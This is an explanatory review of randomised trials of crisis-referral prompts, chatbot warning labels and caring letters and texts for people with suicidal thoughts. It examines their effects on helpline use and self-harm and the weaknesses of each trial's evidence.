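Koko ran an app where people posted about stressful situations and helped each other see them differently. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment and Intervention*, Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock (2019) randomised all 39,450 people who signed up during six weeks of 2017, as each opened an account. Morris co-founded Koko. Users had agreed to research only by accepting Koko's general terms, and the researchers acknowledge that it is an open ethical question how much to tell people in such trials.

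Most of these people took no further part in the trial. A classifier flagged the 1,580 who did because a post suggested a crisis, and human moderators helped when its result was uncertain. The treatment group had 775 of the flagged users and the control group had 805. Randomising people before they were flagged does not bias the comparison, because the app treated both groups identically until then. About a third of the flagged users replied that they were not in crisis or had been writing about someone else, but they stayed in the trial.

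Both groups saw a list of crisis services suited to their country and problem. The control group then went back to using the app. The treatment group first got the question "Be honest, how likely are you to try the resources I just shared?" About 22% answered "very likely" and got no further prompts. The others saw a menu of five common objections and could tap one to read a reply of a few sentences. The objections chosen most often were wanting only to chat (53%), not wanting the police called (43%) and having thoughts that were too intense (31%). Users worried about the police could read that fewer than 1% of calls lead to an emergency visit.

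When Koko had earlier asked users why they avoided crisis services, about 13% said they were not really in danger and could handle things themselves. The researchers deliberately left this common objection off the menu because the software could not check whether it was true, and they feared that contradicting these users would feel dismissive and make them less likely to seek help.

Five hours after showing the list, the app asked users whether they had tried any of the services. Half of those who replied did so within about 11 hours of seeing the list. In the treatment group, 48.9% said yes, compared with 39.8% in the control group, a relative increase of 23% (95% confidence interval 3% to 46%). The absolute difference was nine percentage points, or one more person who reported trying a service for every 11 who got the extra exchange.

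But only 652 people, or 41%, answered. Of those who did not, 50.6% were at high risk, meaning that they had reported a past attempt, a current plan or significant suicidal thoughts, compared with 45.8% of those who answered. This difference may be due to chance, and it would not by itself create a false benefit, since equal numbers of high-risk people could have not answered in both experimental groups. But the people behind the result were at slightly lower risk than everyone the app flagged.

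The benefit itself could be false if people's reasons for not answering differed between the groups. Suppose some people in the treatment group felt nagged by the extra questions and ignored both the helpline and the survey. The survey would then miss many of the people the treatment failed to help. A modest imbalance would be enough to erase the benefit. If 30% of the non-responders in the treatment group and 37% of those in the control group used a service, the overall rate would be about 38% in both groups.

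Jaroszewski and colleagues estimated the missing answers from what they knew about each person, and their result hardly changed. This method can correct for recorded differences such as risk level, but not for irritation, which nobody recorded. They also calculated the rates by counting every non-responder as not having used a service. The treatment group still had a higher rate (20.5% versus 16.1%), but this calculation assumes that non-responders in both groups behaved alike.

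It is also unclear whether people who said they had tried a service had called a counsellor or only opened a web page. Of the responders who had told the app they were not in crisis, 41% later reported using a crisis service. The researchers suspect that some of them had denied a real crisis, though others may have tapped a link out of curiosity. For more than four in ten of all those who reported using a service, the trial's records do not show which one. Thomas Insel, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, points out in *Chatbot Safety* that nobody verified the calls, and expects the true number was far lower.

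### The Dutch helpline trial

A Dutch team adapted Koko's method and recorded whether people clicked instead of relying on their memories. The Dutch suicide prevention helpline, 113, offers an anonymous self-test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 70% of those who take it score above the threshold for severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the page about contacting the helpline.

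*Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline* (Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial from late 2022 that randomised 1,222 people who had scored above that threshold. The trial excluded people who were already very likely to call and sent them straight to the helpline's contact details. Participants answered a question about why they might not want to talk to a counsellor. The control group then read the website's usual advice, while the treatment group read advice tailored to their answer, with quotations from a person who had sought help and from two counsellors. Finally, everyone chose between two buttons, "exit" and "helpline".

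The tailored advice did not increase clicks. Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of the treatment group chose the helpline, compared with 35.7% of the control group. The figures are compatible with anything from about nine percentage points fewer clicks to four points more. The result was similar for men, whom the helpline particularly wanted to reach because they die by suicide more often than women but use its chat service less.

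People did become more willing to call later. Before the advice, both groups rated their likelihood of contacting the helpline at about 2.4 out of 5. Afterwards, the average was 2.78 in the treatment group and 2.55 in the control group. The helpline is anonymous, so the researchers could not tell whether anyone went on to contact it.

The most common reason for not calling was "I don't think that my problems are serious enough". Nearly a third of the treatment group chose it, although everyone in the trial had severe suicidal thoughts. It resembles the objection Koko's researchers had left off their menu. The Dutch team could answer it with more confidence because it had each person's test score, while Koko had mainly a post and a few short answers.

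More people dropped out of the treatment group (40%) than the control group (34%). The difference could be chance, or the longer page may have led some people to leave. If the people who left were the most reluctant to call, the treatment group's click rate is inflated.

### Why the two trials could disagree

| | Koko | Dutch helpline |
|---|---|---|
| Who took part | App users whose posts suggested a crisis | Website visitors with severe suicidal thoughts who were not very likely to call |
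| Control group | List of crisis services | Question about reasons for not calling, then general advice |
| Treatment group | The same list, a question about likelihood of using it, and replies to objections | The same question, then tailored advice |
| Outcome | Said they had tried a service, usually hours later | Clicked a helpline button within minutes |
| Treatment and control results | 48.9% and 39.8% | 33.1% and 35.7% |
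| Share with a result | 41% | 63% |

The control groups differed in a way that could explain much of the disagreement. Koko's control group only saw a list, while the Dutch control group also had to think about why they did not want to call. If thinking about one's reasons is what helps, the benefit would show up in the Koko trial but not in the Dutch trial, because both Dutch groups did this. Jaroszewski and colleagues suggest that just asking people how likely they were to use the services may have affected what they did.

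The Dutch click rates fit this explanation. About a third of each group chose the helpline, whereas fewer than 10% of ordinary test-takers visit the contact page, even though the trial had left out the keenest callers. But the people in the trial had volunteered to help improve the test, and a final choice between two buttons is hard to overlook, so the question may not have caused the higher rate. A trial could test this by adding a third group that gets neither the question nor the tailored advice.

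The difference in timing may also matter. Someone who will not talk to a stranger at the end of a web questionnaire may feel ready that evening, and the Dutch trial would have missed that call. The rise in stated willingness is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because people in the Koko trial who said they were very likely to use a service were more likely to report doing so (69%) than those who said they were not (43%). Both figures are self-reported, however, and someone who told an app that they would probably call may be reluctant to admit later that they did not.

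Chance may also account for some of the gap. A true increase of about 10% in the use of services would fall just within both trials' ranges of uncertainty. A company that adopted Koko's exchange because of the 23% figure should therefore expect a smaller benefit, and possibly none if its existing message already includes a question about what is stopping people.

Both groups in each trial were directed to sources of help. The results therefore concern how to improve a crisis referral, but without a comparison group that received no message, they can't establish whether giving a referral helps or harms.

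### Repeating the prompt for two weeks

Koko and the Dutch helpline tested a single exchange, but a chatbot's banner may appear to the same person many times. In *Automated Real-Time Tool for Promoting Crisis Resource Use for Suicide Risk (ResourceBot)*, Coppersmith, Bentley and colleagues (2024) tested repeated prompts with 74 American adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week. They had reason to be hopeful, because brief automated interventions had increased reported use of crisis services in two trials they cite, the Koko trial and a similar one.

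Participants answered up to six phone surveys a day for two weeks. If someone rated their intent to kill themselves above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10, the app immediately sent ResourceBot, at most once a day. It asked whether they were having a hard time, offered services to call or text, asked what might stop them from using these, and replied to their reasons. The team had first required a rating above 3, but in a pilot with eight people that triggered ResourceBot only twice in 369 surveys.

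The app sent ResourceBot 221 times to 36 people, who opened and submitted it 87% of the time. An hour after each submission, the app asked whether they had used a crisis service. None of the 165 replies said yes. The most common reasons for not using one were that people did not think it would help (46%) and that they had handled things on their own (42%). In 15% of replies, people said they had felt better without using one.

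The high response rate overstates how much participants engaged with ResourceBot, because they could submit it while skipping its questions. They skipped the first question 56 times out of 192. Participants also earned money for answering the study's surveys, which may have made them more willing than ordinary app users to open one more prompt.

A third of the participants had already called a crisis line, as ResourceBot was recommending, and they rated its helpfulness at 1.1 out of 5 on average. Two or three sentences can correct a false belief about the police, but they are unlikely to persuade someone who has had a bad experience with a crisis line. Anna, the Czech interviewee who argued with her chatbot, had raised the same objection.

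The study had no control group, so it does not show that ResourceBot was useless. Some people may have felt better for the attention, or called a helpline more than an hour later. In a separate survey each evening, three participants reported using some form of crisis support that day. One had called a crisis line, one had gone to group therapy and one could not remember. The study was also too small to rule out a small benefit. If one person in 20 would call after a prompt like this, a study of 35 people would still find no callers about one time in six.

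ResourceBot also shows that clicks on crisis information are not a reliable measure of whether people contact a service. Participants could open a list of crisis services in the app at any time, and they selected a service from it 199 times, but almost nobody reported contacting anyone. Some may have been exploring the app or saving a number for later. If the researchers had counted only clicks, they might have reported that people with suicidal thoughts used the crisis information often.

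### Non-human reminders and safety nudges

The experiments so far have used scripted menus and surveys rather than modern chatbots. Several studies from 2026 tested labels or warnings on conversations with AI, but none appears to have measured suicidal thoughts or recruited people because they had them.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test of reminding users that a chatbot is not human, a preregistered experiment with 2,610 adults. Participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take their side. One group saw no label, and another saw a banner throughout the chat that read "This chatbot is AI, not human". Two other groups saw warnings that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one of these warnings added that this can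 harm relationships and wellbeing.

Compared with no label, a banner saying the chatbot was not human made no detectable difference to anything the researchers measured, including how much people trusted the chatbot, how understood and cared for they felt, and how convinced they were that they had been right in the conflict. On that last measure, the sample was large enough that an effect much larger than a seventh of a standard deviation is unlikely.

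The banner neither weakened the chatbot's influence, as supporters of reminders hope it will, nor made users feel less cared for, as critics fear. The result fits the critics' point that users already know they are talking to a chatbot, since a label that tells people nothing new should change little.

This experiment is much weaker evidence about lonely people attached to a companion app. The participants had just met the chatbot and exchanged only eight messages with it, so they had little attachment to lose. The banner was also there from the start, whereas a reminder three hours into an intimate conversation interrupts it. The researchers did not ask about loneliness or distress, so they could not have detected the harm that worries critics most.

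The stronger warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot and made people a little less likely to want to use it again. But people who saw them were no more willing to apologise or repair the relationship than people who saw no label. A wellbeing message could fail in the same way if users agree that they should rest or call someone but keep typing.

A label may even increase some people's trust. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory experiment with 52 participants, found that some took disclaimers on AI-generated information as evidence that the system was honest and aware of its limits. If reminders that a chatbot is not human have the same effect, users might confide in it more, as critics predict. However, the study was small, and a disclaimer about accuracy is a different message.

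Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (*Safety Nudges*, September 2026) tested warnings that responded to what a chatbot had just written. They built a browser extension in which a second AI model checks each reply from ChatGPT or Claude for 14 kinds of problem, such as overconfidence, flattery or claims to have human feelings. Most of the warnings are not wellbeing messages, because they comment on the chatbot rather than the user's mood, but the study shows how people react to frequent automated warnings during ordinary use.

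The study followed 45 frequent chatbot users for two weeks. The extension recorded its warnings without showing them in the first week and showed them in the second. Afterwards, 44 of the 45 agreed that the tool had made them more aware of possible harms, but their behaviour changed much less. They questioned, checked or corrected the chatbot after 8.7% of hidden warnings and 10.8% of visible ones, a difference that was not statistically significant in a within-person comparison. Participants also reported seeking other viewpoints less often in the second week. Everyone had the weeks in the same order, so other changes in what they were doing could explain this decrease.

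Of the common types of warning, users liked those about human-like language least. They rated only 42% of these as helpful, compared with 80% of warnings about relying on a chatbot for health or legal matters. Some users had sought out a supportive conversation and did not want a warning about it. This suggests that reminders that a chatbot is not human may be least welcome to the people they are meant for, but unwelcome reminders are not necessarily harmful.

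The extension also displayed "No issues detected" when it found no problem, and some users took this to mean that the reply was accurate. Chatbots rarely tell users when their crisis classifier finds nothing, but users who know that a banner exists may draw a similar conclusion when it doesn't appear. Someone who already doubts that their problems are serious enough for a helpline could take the banner's absence as confirmation. Nobody has tested this, and Elangovan and colleagues could not have, because only one of their recorded conversations was mainly about mental health.

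### Break reminders and helpline wording

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned chatbot users to get a break reminder or not. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reported that OpenAI judges ChatGPT by whether people return, not by how long they stay. That goal is better for users' sleep than maximising session length, but a reminder could succeed by this measure without anyone sleeping more, because a user who dismisses it and returns the next morning counts as a success.

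*Wearable AR for Restorative Breaks* (2026) is the closest test of a reminder, though it didn't involve a chatbot. It asked 16 people to compare ways of taking a break, including a plain reminder with a countdown, a video and an interactive story shown through augmented reality. Nine ranked the plain reminder last. Some found it easy to ignore, and the countdown often caused "time anxiety". Eleven liked the interactive story best, which suggests that people may need something to do during a break as well as permission to take one. The sample was small and no one in it was in crisis, so the results only justify testing different designs.

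*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) tested a break from AI without the reminder. People assigned to stop using AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely than a comparison group (P = 0.028). They also seemed more satisfied with their social lives, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. This gives some support to the idea that time away from a chatbot leads people to reconnect with each other.

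However, two weeks without AI is a far larger change than a pause at two in the morning. For a break reminder to have the same benefit, users would have to follow it and spend the time with other people, or at least sleep. Participants in the deactivation study knew they would be without AI for a fortnight and could make other plans. Someone who gets an unexpected pop-up at night has fewer options. Loneliness could also improve on average even if a few people lost their only source of comfort.

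There also appears to be no published trial comparing different wordings of a chatbot's helpline message. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* describes local helplines that users can message with one click, so they don't have to look up a number. The Koko and Dutch trials suggest testing this one-click option against a message that first asks why the person is reluctant to contact a helpline. They also suggest measuring helpline contact several hours later, since a count of immediate clicks may miss people who need time to decide.

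### What these outcomes leave out

None of these experiments compared how many people in each group harmed themselves, attempted suicide or died. People in the Koko trial were asked one question within about a day, and the Dutch trial ended when people pressed a button. Even a verified call to a helpline would not show that the caller was safer, because that depends on what the helpline does for them.

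A higher click rate could also hide harm to people who do not click. Suppose Koko's exchange goes to 100,000 people in crisis and leads 4,400 more of them to contact a service, which is roughly the gain in the trial if every non-responder is counted as not having used a service. If contact prevents self-harm in one of every 200 of these people, 22 fewer people harm themselves. But suppose that being pressed about their reasons also makes some of the other 95,600 feel more hopeless, and that one in 2,000 of the 95,600 harms themselves as a result, or about 48 more people. Self-harm would then rise overall, even though the exchange would still appear to work in the trial's results.

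## Trials that counted self-harm and suicide

Medical researchers have run trials long enough, and in one case large enough, to compare how many people harmed themselves. None of these trials involved a chatbot. Clinics and hospitals contacted patients who had already reported suicidal thoughts or harmed themselves, and most of the researchers then searched hospital and death records. One very large trial found more self-harm among people offered online help. Several trials of letters, postcards and texts found less, at least on some measures.

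### The Suicide Prevention Outreach Trial

The psychiatrist Gregory Simon and colleagues reported the largest of these trials in *Effect of Offering Care Management or Online Dialectical Behavior Therapy Skills Training* (2022). Four American health systems routinely gave patients a questionnaire at mental health visits and at primary care visits for depression. One item covers how often the patient has had thoughts of death or self-harm in the past two weeks. Between March 2015 and September 2018, the researchers used health records to find 18,882 adults who had answered "more than half the days" or "nearly every day". They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups.

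The first group continued with their usual care and were never told about the study. The second could join a *care management* programme, in which a clinician regularly sent questions about suicide risk, recommended follow-up appointments and helped the patient get to them. The third could take an online course in four skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, the treatment that the WISE Teens lessons drew on. Both programmes were offered in addition to usual care.

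*Population-based outreach versus care as usual to prevent suicide attempt* (Simon, Beck and colleagues, 2016) describes the course, which taught people to observe their experience without judging it, do the same with a painful emotion, act against the urge that an emotion brings, and slow their breathing. Each skill had teaching videos, exercises, worksheets and clips of people who had used it in their own lives. A coach with a master's degree in mental health wrote to patients after each visit to encourage them, and sent reminders to those who had stopped visiting. The reminders came every month at first and later every two months, according to *Population-based outreach to prevent suicidal behavior among outpatients reporting frequent suicidal ideation* (Simon and Shortreed).

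Most of this contact went through the message system patients already used to write to their doctors. The invitation began with an expression of care and concern, then described the programme and explained that it was research and that patients could refuse. Anyone who did not answer got a reminder, and the team repeated the invitation after four and eight weeks.

Over 18 months, 540 people in the three groups harmed themselves, 45 of them fatally. There were 162 in usual care, 172 in care management and 206 in skills training. After allowing for people whose records ended early, that comes to 3.10%, 3.27% and 3.92%, according to Psychiatric News Alert's *Two Low-Intensity Outreach Programs Fail to Reduce Self-Harm Risk, Study Finds* (2022). Skills training was therefore associated with

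3.92% − 3.10% = 0.82 percentage points

more self-harm, or about one extra person for every 122 who were offered it. The paper's abstract gives 3.27% for usual care as well, which would make it one in 154. That looks like a misprint, because it repeats the figure for care management although the two groups were almost the same size and usual care had ten fewer cases. NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory's *SPOT Finds No Reduction in Suicide Risk for At-Risk Adults* (2022) also gives 3.1%.

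The main result was a *hazard ratio*, the rate of self-harm in one group divided by the rate in another over the follow-up. For skills training compared with usual care, it was 1.29, with a 97.5% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.64. This interval is wider than the more common 95% interval to compensate for the higher chance of a false positive when a trial compares two programmes with usual care.

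The data are therefore compatible with an increase in the rate of self-harm of between 2% and 64%. At the risk seen in usual care, a 2% increase would mean one extra person self-harming for about every 1,600 offered the course, and a 64% increase would mean one for every 50. The evidence that the course failed to protect people is much stronger than the evidence that it did serious harm. The trial showed no clear effect of care management in either direction (hazard ratio 1.07, 0.84 to 1.37).

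### Did the course cause more self-harm or only reveal more?

The researchers had not expected an increase. In a talk about the results, Simon and Shortreed said one of their first questions was whether they had mixed up the group labels. They also asked whether the result could come from *detection bias*, a false difference that appears because one group's events are more likely to be noticed or recorded. A patient who has been writing to a coach about suicidal thoughts might be more willing to go to hospital after self-harm, or to tell a doctor that an injury was deliberate.

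The team had planned two further analyses to check whether the course had only made patients readier to seek help. The first counted only self-harm that led to death or a hospital stay, because people have less choice about seeking care for injuries that serious. The difference should have shrunk if it only reflected more help-seeking, but it did not, with a hazard ratio of 1.34. The interval was wide enough to include no effect (0.94 to 1.91), as expected with fewer cases.

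The second analysis added injuries and poisonings that doctors had not originally recorded as self-harm. If the course had only made patients more open about their intent, some self-harm in the usual care group would be hidden among these cases, and adding them would bring the groups closer together. The hazard ratio fell to 1.17 (0.97 to 1.41). This could be a sign of detection bias, but adding ordinary accidents, which the course would not be expected to affect, would also pull the ratio towards 1. Together, the two checks make it unlikely that better detection explains the whole increase, though it may explain some of it.

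### Chance, harmful lessons or discouragement

Chance could plausibly explain this result. The published interval implies that if the course had no effect, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur in about one trial in 60. Chance is also more plausible because, before the trial, most experts would have thought harm less likely than benefit. No other trial appears to have repeated this programme on a similar scale.

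The lessons may have hurt people. Some of the school programmes that taught similar skills left pupils worse off, and three of the four skills in the outreach trial involve either paying close attention to feelings people may be trying to escape or resisting those feelings. The Mental Elf's *Low intensity treatments for self-harm or suicidal behaviour* questions why the team chose these skills, and argues that teaching them outside a full course of therapy, without meeting in person, might make them less effective or even harmful.

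But few patients saw much of the lessons. Only 39% of those offered the course took part, and fewer than 10% watched anything beyond a short introductory video (Fruhbauerova, Huh and Whiteside, 2025, *User-Reported Mechanisms of Change on a Suicide Prevention Website*). Even if that means 10% of everyone offered the course, rather than of those who took part, it is at most about 620 people. The skills group had roughly 43 more cases of self-harm than its size would predict. To account for those cases, the lessons would have had to cause self-harm in about one of every 14 people who watched them, which is hard to believe.

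Fruhbauerova and colleagues suggest that low use, rather than a fault in the course, may explain the bad result. One of them, Ursula Whiteside, helped run the outreach trial and works for an organisation with a similar website. Low use would explain why the course didn't help, but it can't explain an increase, because people who ignore a harmless course should do about as well as people who never heard of it. If the increase is real, something about being offered the course, starting it or being reminded of it must have done harm.

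According to The Mental Elf, Simon's team suggested that such limited help may have disappointed some people and left them less hopeful. The pattern of participation is consistent with this explanation. In both programmes, people who took part for less than three months had the highest risk of self-harm, while those who declined the invitation had the lowest. Those who never replied, or who stayed for longer than three months, were in between.

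Early dropout was also far more common in the skills course. Simon and Shortreed report that 2,416 people started it and 767 were still taking part after three months, so about 1,650 had stopped. In care management, 1,927 started and about 315 stopped within three months. If the course harmed only the people who dropped out, their risk would have had to almost double, from about 3% to nearly 6%. That is a large effect, but more plausible than one in 14.

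The problem with this explanation is that patients chose whether to stay. People whose lives were getting worse may have stopped logging in and later harmed themselves for the same reason. Declining an invitation is also unlikely to have protected anyone; those who declined had probably started to feel better or already had good care. Patients in usual care got no invitation, so the researchers could not identify those who would have started a course and dropped it.

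The explanation with the least support is that online coaching replaced better care, such as appointments with a therapist, because the three groups used other mental health services about equally over 12 months. Letters to American veterans have been associated with more use of outpatient mental health care, according to The Hospitalist. But visit counts can't show whether patients told their therapists less because they had already told a coach.

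It is also unclear whether the course was worse than care management. The trial did not compare the two directly, and a rough calculation from the published counts (206 and 172) suggests that chance could explain the difference. Both programmes began with the same kind of unrequested message about suicidal thoughts, so the results don't rule out a small harm from the outreach itself. The course may have added to that harm, or its higher count may be due to chance.

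### What critics and the trial team concluded

Barbara Stanley and Lisa Dixon of Columbia University wrote an editorial to accompany the trial. In a passage that Gratzer quotes in a psychiatry newsletter, they pointed out that most people with suicidal thoughts never harm themselves, so even this large trial was probably too small to detect a benefit. They also thought the problem may have been how the health systems delivered the programmes, rather than the therapies behind them. Both points are good reasons not to give up on dialectical behaviour therapy, which has reduced self-harm in volunteers who got the full treatment, but they do less to explain why the skills group did worse than people who got no message.

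Simon accepts much of the point about delivery. He told the NIH Pragmatic Trials Collaboratory that a team that gets no immediate feedback cannot know how patients are reacting to its messages, and that it should stop contacting anyone who finds them unhelpful. Simon and Shortreed also asked whether they had skipped a step between earlier trials, which gave intensive therapy to a few hundred motivated volunteers, and their own, which offered something much weaker to thousands of people who had not asked for it. According to a summary from the Duke Clinical Research Institute, offering the programmes to people who were not looking for them may not have been helpful.

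The trial matters for chatbots because its patients, like users who set off a crisis classifier, were identified from what they had written about themselves and then got a message they had not requested. Trained clinicians wrote to them, and the trial still found no benefit. However, the figure of one extra person in 122 cannot be applied to a banner or a pop-up. A patient might have received reminders for a year, while a banner may appear once. The patients also already had a doctor, which many chatbot users do not.

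### Letters that asked for nothing

The case for protection begins with a study by the Californian psychiatrist Jerome Motto, who in 1969 started recruiting people at high risk who had left hospital and had refused or stopped further treatment. He sent some of them short letters with messages such as "We hope things are going well for you". National Elf Service's *Brief interventions after suicide attempts* traces the letters partly to his own experience of getting letters as a soldier in the Second World War. *Development and Implementation of Postdischarge Text Messages to Adolescents With Suicidal Thoughts* explains that the letters did not ask people to come in for treatment or to look after themselves.

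Motto and the statistician Alan Bostrom published the long-term results in 2001. They had randomised 843 patients to get either letters at least four times a year for five years or no letters. Fewer people in the letter group died by suicide. The difference was statistically significant over the first two years, then gradually shrank and was gone by the fourteenth year.

This is one of very few trials in which a message appears to have reduced deaths, and later studies have not settled whether the finding holds. Skopp, Smolenski and colleagues, in *Caring contacts for suicide prevention*, pooled six trials of caring contacts with 6,218 participants in four countries. People who got the messages made fewer suicide attempts in the first year. The results for deaths, emergency visits and hospital stays were compatible with either a decrease or an increase.

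The people who received letters from Motto's team had turned down treatment, so the letters may have been their only contact with anyone who knew what they had been through. A chatbot user with no friends or doctor might be in a similar position, but the message would come from a product they were already using rather than from a person who had remembered them months later.

### Automated texts after a hospital visit

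*Efficacy of a short message service brief contact intervention (SMS-SOS)* (Stevens, Sperandei and colleagues, 2024) reports a Sydney trial of messages much closer to a chatbot's. The trial enrolled 804 patients whom three hospitals had treated for self-harm. All got the usual aftercare, and 373 also got nine text messages over the following year. The texts addressed patients by name, expressed concern and encouraged them to call a crisis team or helpline if needed. Patients knew that the texts were automated and that they could not reply to them.

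Over 24 months, the group that got texts had 22% fewer repeat hospital visits for self-harm per person (95% confidence interval 9% to 34%). But almost the same share of each group came back at least once, 24.1% with texts and 25.3% without. The time to a first repeat did not differ either, with a hazard ratio of 0.96 (0.72 to 1.26). The texts therefore seem to have reduced how often some people harmed themselves again without changing how many people did so.

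Those percentages come to about 90 people with texts and 109 without. The published rates imply that the two groups made roughly 255 and 380 return visits, or 2.8 and 3.5 per person. Stevens and colleagues report 123 fewer visits in the text group, but that group was smaller, and with equal groups the gap would have been about 70. Five people with 14 extra visits each could account for that gap if they all happened to be assigned to the control group. The researchers tested for this kind of clustering, and the result fell just short of statistical significance, which is only weak reassurance.

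The two groups may not have been fully comparable. Only patients assigned to texts had to consent, and the trial excluded those who refused. If people with many episodes of self-harm were more likely to refuse, the texts would seem more effective than they were. The 88 patients excluded because they declined or were ineligible were slightly less likely than the others to return to hospital. This is mildly reassuring, but it does not show how many times they returned.

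Four people died by suicide in the control group and none in the text group. If the texts had no effect, all four deaths would still fall in the larger control group about 8% of the time, so this difference is weak evidence of protection. The apparent reduction in repeat visits appeared only among women, who had 27% fewer when sent texts. The researchers analysed men and women separately only after the trial, so this pattern may also be due to chance.

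An earlier Australian trial of postcards, *Postcards from the EDge*, found much the same pattern. According to Berrouiguet, Alavi and colleagues (2014), in *SIAM (Suicide intervention assisted by messages)*, 15.1% of the postcard group and 17.3% of the control group harmed themselves again within a year, a difference that was not significant. But the postcard group had 45% fewer repeat episodes. Because two trials in different decades found fewer episodes without clearly fewer people repeating self-harm, it is less likely that a few patients skewed the results by chance. Messages may help people who harm themselves repeatedly get through some of their crises.

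SIAM, a plan for a French trial of texts, addressed a weakness of the Sydney schedule. About a third of repeat attempts happen within 30 days of leaving hospital, but the Sydney trial sent its first text after a month. Berrouiguet's team planned to send the first text after 48 hours and the next two within about two weeks. Each would come from a psychiatric emergency number answered day and night, and could mention the patient's doctor and next appointment. The researchers hoped to reduce the share of patients who made another attempt within six months from 18% to 9%. With 530 patients, the trial could easily miss a smaller benefit.

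### Texts to soldiers and Marines

Katherine Comtois and colleagues (2019) tested caring texts with 658 American soldiers and Marines who had suicidal thoughts. The texts began the day after enrolment and continued for a year, with one on each person's birthday. They made no clear difference to the main outcomes, which were current suicidal thoughts and suicide-risk incidents that led to a medical evacuation or hospital stay. They also had no clear effect on emergency visits.

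The group that got texts did better on two other measures. Its members were less likely to report any suicidal thoughts during the year, and 9% reported a suicide attempt, compared with 15% of the others. Stevens and colleagues summarise this trial as finding no effect on attempts, but Penn State's review of such programmes also describes fewer attempts in that group.

Attempts were not the main outcome the researchers had chosen to test, and when a trial measures several outcomes, one or two may look favourable by chance. About 30% of participants also did not complete the final assessment, which raises the same doubt as the missing answers in the Koko trial. The fall in attempts agrees with the pooled result of Skopp and colleagues, but this trial was probably one of the six they combined, so the two findings do not fully confirm each other.

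According to Stevens and colleagues, emailing similar messages to American veterans did not reduce their hospital visits or self-reported suicide attempts. Penn State's review also describes some studies of contact after a crisis in which the people contacted had more repeat self-harm or worse symptoms than the control group.

### The newest pooled results

The psychologist Stephanie Homan and colleagues published the latest large review in March 2026. They found 36 randomised trials of brief help for adults who had attempted suicide, with about 9,500 participants. People who received this help were 28% less likely to attempt suicide again over an average of ten months, according to the University of Zurich's *Brief Interventions Reduce Risk of Renewed Suicide Attempt*.

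That figure is weak evidence about automated messages. Nearly half of the trials tested short courses of therapy, typically a few meetings with a therapist, and the evidence was strongest for these. Eleven tested remote contacts such as letters, texts and calls, but their results were too few or too varied for a firm conclusion. The review found no clear reduction in self-harm as a separate outcome, but only four trials had data on it, and the researchers rated the certainty of that evidence as very low.

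There is more evidence that help from other people prevents suicide deaths. *Methods and efficacy of social support interventions in preventing suicide* pooled ten trials that counted deaths and found about half as many suicides among people who received social support (risk ratio 0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.85). Attempts fell by 12%, which could be due to chance. Halving deaths while preventing so few attempts would be odd, so the estimate for deaths, which is based on small numbers, probably overstates the benefit. The support in these trials took many forms, and a message on a screen would be among the weakest.

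### Why the results might differ

In Britain, Olive Bennewith and colleagues tested a message that, like a crisis referral, pointed people towards help. General practitioners wrote to patients who had harmed themselves, inviting them to an appointment. *Brief interventions for suicidal ideation in primary care* reports that about 58% of these patients saw their doctor within six weeks, compared with 57% of the control group. The letter therefore hardly changed how many patients saw their doctor.

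| Trial | Sender | Content | What it asked of people | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outreach trial: skills course | Coach at the patient's health system | Invitation, online lessons, encouragement, reminders | To watch, practise and come back | Usual care, no contact | More people harmed themselves (hazard ratio 1.29) |
| Outreach trial: care management | Clinician at the patient's health system | Invitation, questions about risk, advice on appointments | To answer questions and attend appointments | Usual care, no contact | No clear difference (hazard ratio 1.07) |
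| Motto's letters | Motto's research team | Short good wishes | Nothing | No letters | Fewer suicides, significant in the first two years |
| Sydney texts | Hospital, by an automated system | Concern and crisis numbers | To call if they needed help | Usual care | 22% fewer repeat visits, but no fewer people repeating |
| US military texts | Research team | Brief caring texts | Nothing | Usual care | No clear difference in main outcomes; fewer reported attempts |
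| British doctors' letters | Patient's general practitioner | Invitation to an appointment | To make and attend the appointment | Usual care | No clear difference overall |

The table suggests that messages do better when recipients have less to do. The letters that wished people well required nothing of them, whereas people could give up on the skills course and were then reminded that they had. Someone who already feels like a burden or a failure may see an unfinished course as further proof. The Sydney texts fall in between, since they suggested a call but nobody checked whether the patient had made one.

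Care management doesn't fit this explanation well, because it also required a lot of effort from patients, for up to a year, yet had no clear effect on self-harm. Perhaps this is because a clinician replied to what patients reported and adjusted the schedule to their level of risk, or because most of the people who joined stayed. Care management may also have done a little harm that the trial could not detect.

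The trials also differ in whom they contacted. About 20% of the Sydney patients returned to hospital for self-harm within a year, while about 3% of the outreach trial's usual care group harmed themselves in 18 months, so there was more self-harm for messages to prevent in the Sydney group. Messages to the Sydney patients also referred to a recent emergency that both they and the hospital knew about. The outreach patients had ticked a box on a form and may not have expected anyone to write to them about it. A chatbot's classifier picks out people more like the outreach patients.

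The effect may also depend on whether a person has harmed themselves before. In Bennewith's trial, the letters were associated with 43% lower odds of repeat self-harm among patients who had harmed themselves before the episode that brought them into the study, but 32% higher odds among those who had not. A French trial of telephone calls also found no benefit for people after a first attempt. But Berrouiguet and colleagues report that a card with a 24-hour phone number, the closest thing in this research to a crisis banner, helped only people after a first attempt. Because these subgroup results conflict, they give a company no sound basis for showing a banner to one group and hiding it from the other.

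The trials seem to disagree partly because their researchers counted different things. The outreach trial mainly measured the time until a person first harmed themselves. By that measure, the Sydney texts had no clear effect either, and the two trials' intervals overlap. The Sydney result of "22% fewer" looks protective because it also includes repeat visits, which the outreach trial's main analysis left out, so it is not directly comparable with that trial's "29% more".

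Patients were not randomised between these trials, which took place in different countries over half a century, with different patients and usual care. Any of these factors could explain the differences in their results as well as the wording of the messages could. To find out whether demands in a message do harm, researchers would have to send similar patients messages from the same sender that differ only in those demands.

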